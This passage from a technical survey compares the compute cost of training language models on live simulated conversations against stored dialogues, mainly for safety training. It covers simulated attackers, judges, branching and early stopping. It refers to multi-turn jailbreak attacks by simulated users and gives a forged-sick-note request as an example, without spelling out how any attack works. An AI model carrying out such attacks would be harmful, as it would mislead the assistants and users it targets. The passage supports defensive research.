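The policy writes six times as much text in the live group, but the amount it writes per trained reply depends on which replies receive a gradient. If all six replies in each conversation do, the group trains 48 replies and the policy writes 300 tokens for each, the same as with a stored history. If only the last reply does, as in ShallowDefend, the policy writes 1,800 tokens per trained reply, and five sixths of that text serves only as context.

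The policy may still learn less from the 48 live replies than from 48 replies scored separately. With one return per conversation, the live replies share eight scores. A trainer could instead sample eight replies to each of the six user messages in the stored history, which would also take 14,400 tokens but would give 48 separate scores.

To turn tokens into computation, a common rule of thumb counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes, and six for each token in training. If the policy, the simulated user and the judge have $N_\pi$, $N_u$ and $N_J$ parameters and process $G_\pi$, $G_u$ and $G_J$ tokens, and the training pass covers $B$ tokens, the total is roughly

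$$2N_\pi G_\pi + 2N_u G_u + 2N_J G_J + 6N_\pi B.$$

With caching, the live group has $G_\pi = G_J = B = 17{,}280$ and $G_u = 14{,}880$. If all three models are the same size, the live group needs only 38% more computation than the stored group. The training pass is the largest part of both totals, because the trainer must process the whole history even when only the last reply counts towards the loss.

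That result depends on the software. All eight stored-history replies share the same history, so if the trainer and judge process it only once, the stored group needs about a fifth as much compute as the live group. The formula also understates how long live conversations take, because a model can process a long passage in parallel but has to write one token at a time, and writing this way usually leaves much of the hardware's capacity unused.

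Model size can affect computation more than the amount of text does. Gao and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter simulator to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. With those sizes, the simulator in this example would write a sixth as much text as the policy but use nearly twice the computation of the policy's generation and training combined.

### What published runs use

| Work | Conversations per seed | Most replies in each | Simulated user | Source of the score |
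|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Script | 13B judge or a rule |
| Hu and colleagues | 5 | 10 | Safety Tutor | The same tutor |
| Suh and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 14B model | 24B and 32B judges |

Ma and colleagues run 16 conversations per opening prompt and allow 12,288 tokens for each conversation after that prompt, so one prompt can take up to 196,608 tokens. They need this many conversations because their reward is either 0 or 1, which makes tied scores common. They reduce computation by using no simulator and, in the rule-based version, no judge. They also train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original model unchanged. This reduces the memory needed for training, but the policy still has to generate every reply.

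Hu and colleagues trained on eight A800 GPUs. With five conversations per seed, their limit of 10,240 tokens per conversation allows at most 51,200 tokens per seed, about a quarter of ShallowDefend's maximum. Their 2,000 seeds average 8.33 user messages, so one pass over the seeds requires roughly 83,000 tutor calls. Using a separate judge and attacker would require nearly twice as many.

Suh and colleagues give the clearest account of a complete run, although they trained for helpfulness rather than safety. Their policy had only 3 billion parameters, and six of their eight A100 GPUs ran other models, two for the simulator and four for the judges. A run took about three days, or 600 GPU-hours, and generated around 100,000 conversations, or roughly 22 GPU-seconds each. They note that similar models need much less compute when a program can check the answers.

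Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter simulator took another 120 GPU-hours, a fifth of what one run used. That is a modest amount of compute given how much better the resulting assistant was, and later runs can reuse the simulator. But each run has to generate its conversations again, and the project's 16 runs took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

Stored data also costs money to produce. Hu and colleagues generated about 105,000 candidate dialogues for training and had GPT-5.2 score all of them, but their two training sets contain fewer than 15,000, so they paid to generate and score about seven dialogues for each one they kept. A fair comparison would include that cost and spread it over every run that uses the data.

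### Letting the simulated user give the score

When the judge is much larger than the policy, it is an obvious place to save compute. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) have the simulated user score the assistant instead. Before each message, the simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, which includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed instructions. The conversation's return is the average of these ratings.

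To train the simulator, they took real conversations from WildChat and had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what the user was probably thinking at each turn, which produced 238,636 evaluations. They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant against 4-billion-parameter simulators, with eight conversations of three exchanges per seed. For comparison, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored every reply instead.

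The table shows the estimated computation for each training run, and the share of WildBench checklist items that the resulting assistant satisfied.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Operations ($10^{19}$) | Items satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | n/a | n/a | 28.8 |
| Prompted | Judge | 5.26 | 39.8 |
| Prompted | Simulator | 2.10 | 40.5 |
| Trained to write messages only | Judge | 5.29 | 40.6 |
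| Trained to evaluate as well | Judge | 5.48 | 41.1 |
| Trained to evaluate as well | Simulator | 2.45 | 41.4 |

With the evaluating simulator, using the judge took 2.24 times as much computation as using the simulator's own ratings. The assistants were about equally good, differing by 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant. Naous and colleagues also tried a smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, but the assistant trained against the evaluating simulator then satisfied only 34.8% of the items.

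The saving is real, but the figures cover only the reinforcement-learning run. They exclude having Gemini write the evaluations and training the simulator on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the final test, so an assistant trained on ratings that imitate Gemini's might have an advantage on it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted simulator's own ratings also worked about as well as the judge's.

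The 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings are only a rough guide to what people think. On the human conversations in SimulatorArena, they had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.24 for the prompted version.

A safety trainer could not use this reward unchanged, because a user who wants a forged sick note is most satisfied when the policy writes one. The simulator would have to rate safety instead of satisfaction, as the Safety Tutor does. That would keep the saving, but the attacker and the judge would again miss the same failures.

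### Cheaper conversations and what they give up

**Scripted users** remove the simulator's computation and five of the 11 generation steps, but the policy still writes all 14,400 tokens. In the example, this saves only about 15% of the computation if the models are the same size, but would save about 60% with a 70-billion-parameter simulator and an 8-billion-parameter policy and judge. A scripted user can't respond to what the policy writes, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge adaptive attackers as an open limitation of their method.

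A smaller simulator can still adapt to the assistant's replies. When Suh and colleagues replaced their fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator with a 7-billion-parameter one, the resulting assistants were statistically indistinguishable. Only increasing the simulator to 32 billion parameters improved the assistant. A simulated attacker may need to be more capable than a simulated ordinary user, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' larger attacker produced the safer defender.

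A simulator's instructions can also add to the cost, since it may have to process them at every turn. *ARGUS* (2026) compares ways of keeping a simulated user on task. Prompted simulators that track the state of the conversation cost substantially more than those that don't, because their prompts are longer. Training the simulator removes the need for worked examples in the prompt, but the 4-billion-parameter *ARGUS* simulator trained by imitation still cost about twice as much per dialogue as a plainly fine-tuned one of the same size.

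**Branching** lets several conversations share a beginning. If the eight conversations in the example split after the third exchange, the policy writes 27 replies instead of 48. If the first three exchanges come from a stored conversation, it writes 24. With a shared beginning, the trainer can't compare different ways of handling those early exchanges, so if the policy hands over the blank template in the second exchange, all eight conversations contain that mistake. A stored beginning also brings back some covariate shift.

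Suh and colleagues suggest short branches from real conversations for a different reason. Short branches give the simulator fewer turns in which to drift away from realistic behaviour. But they also point out that a policy trained on branches of only one or two turns may not learn that asking a clarifying question helps later.

**Optimising one random turn**, as in REFUEL, takes fewer replies per conversation but more per comparison pair. With six exchanges, completing the conversation and then replaying it from a random turn takes 9.5 replies on average and gives one pair. Replaying it from every turn takes 27 replies and gives six pairs, or 4.5 replies per pair. Choosing one random turn makes sense if the trainer prefers pairs from many different conversations to several from the same one.

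**A supervised start** replaces some of the live training with imitation of stored dialogues, which needs no generation by the policy. In the example with equal model sizes, imitating a stored dialogue takes about half as much computation as generating, judging and training on a live one. Imitation provided most of the safety improvement in SaFeR-Steer, so it is probably the best use of limited compute. Its drawback is covariate shift, because the policy learns from another model's histories.

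**Early stopping** reduces token use more than it reduces running time. If two of the eight conversations end after the third exchange, the policy writes six fewer replies, but the group still isn't finished until the other six conversations end. If conversations stop at the first successful attack, the policy also gets no training in recovering from one.

Reusing rollouts for a second round of updates halves the generation and judging per update but leaves the training pass unchanged. If the models are the same size, this saves about a quarter of the computation, but the second round trains on text from a slightly older policy.

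These savings are not additive. A developer who already uses scripts saves nothing by switching to a smaller simulator, and one who trains only the last reply still has to generate all the earlier ones.

### Comparisons at equal compute

No published safety study appears to compare training on stored conversations with training on live ones at equal compute. Ma and colleagues trained every method on the same conversations, which controls for the data. But their method generated 16 multi-turn attempts per script, while imitation and DPO can reuse the same replies for several passes, so the comparison doesn't show how well the other methods would have done with the same compute.

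Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning after imitation, so the full method used more computation than imitation alone. One of their ablations, which compares a scripted user with a live one, comes closer to equal compute. The trainer has to call the Safety Tutor for scores anyway, so the adaptive user's 4.5-point benefit probably required little extra computation. But the policy writes its own earlier replies in both versions, so this ablation doesn't test stored histories.

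Outside safety, Gao and colleagues matched the number of training examples at about 64,000 in each of the main conditions. Live conversations were longer, however, averaging about 3.0 exchanges compared with 1.8 for stored dialogues. Of the stored dialogues, 54% had one exchange and only 3% had five, while the live conversations were spread evenly from one to five. Live training therefore used more computation per example and gave the policy more practice with long conversations, which may explain part of its advantage in later turns.

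An equal-compute test in safety would give live and stored training the same total compute, counting the simulator, the judge and the preparation of stored data. Stored training could use the compute it saves for more seeds, larger groups or a better judge. In the example, the compute for one live group would produce between 1.4 and nearly five stored groups, depending on how efficiently the software handles the shared history. A test at equal running time would favour stored training more strongly, because it generates replies without waiting for a simulated user.
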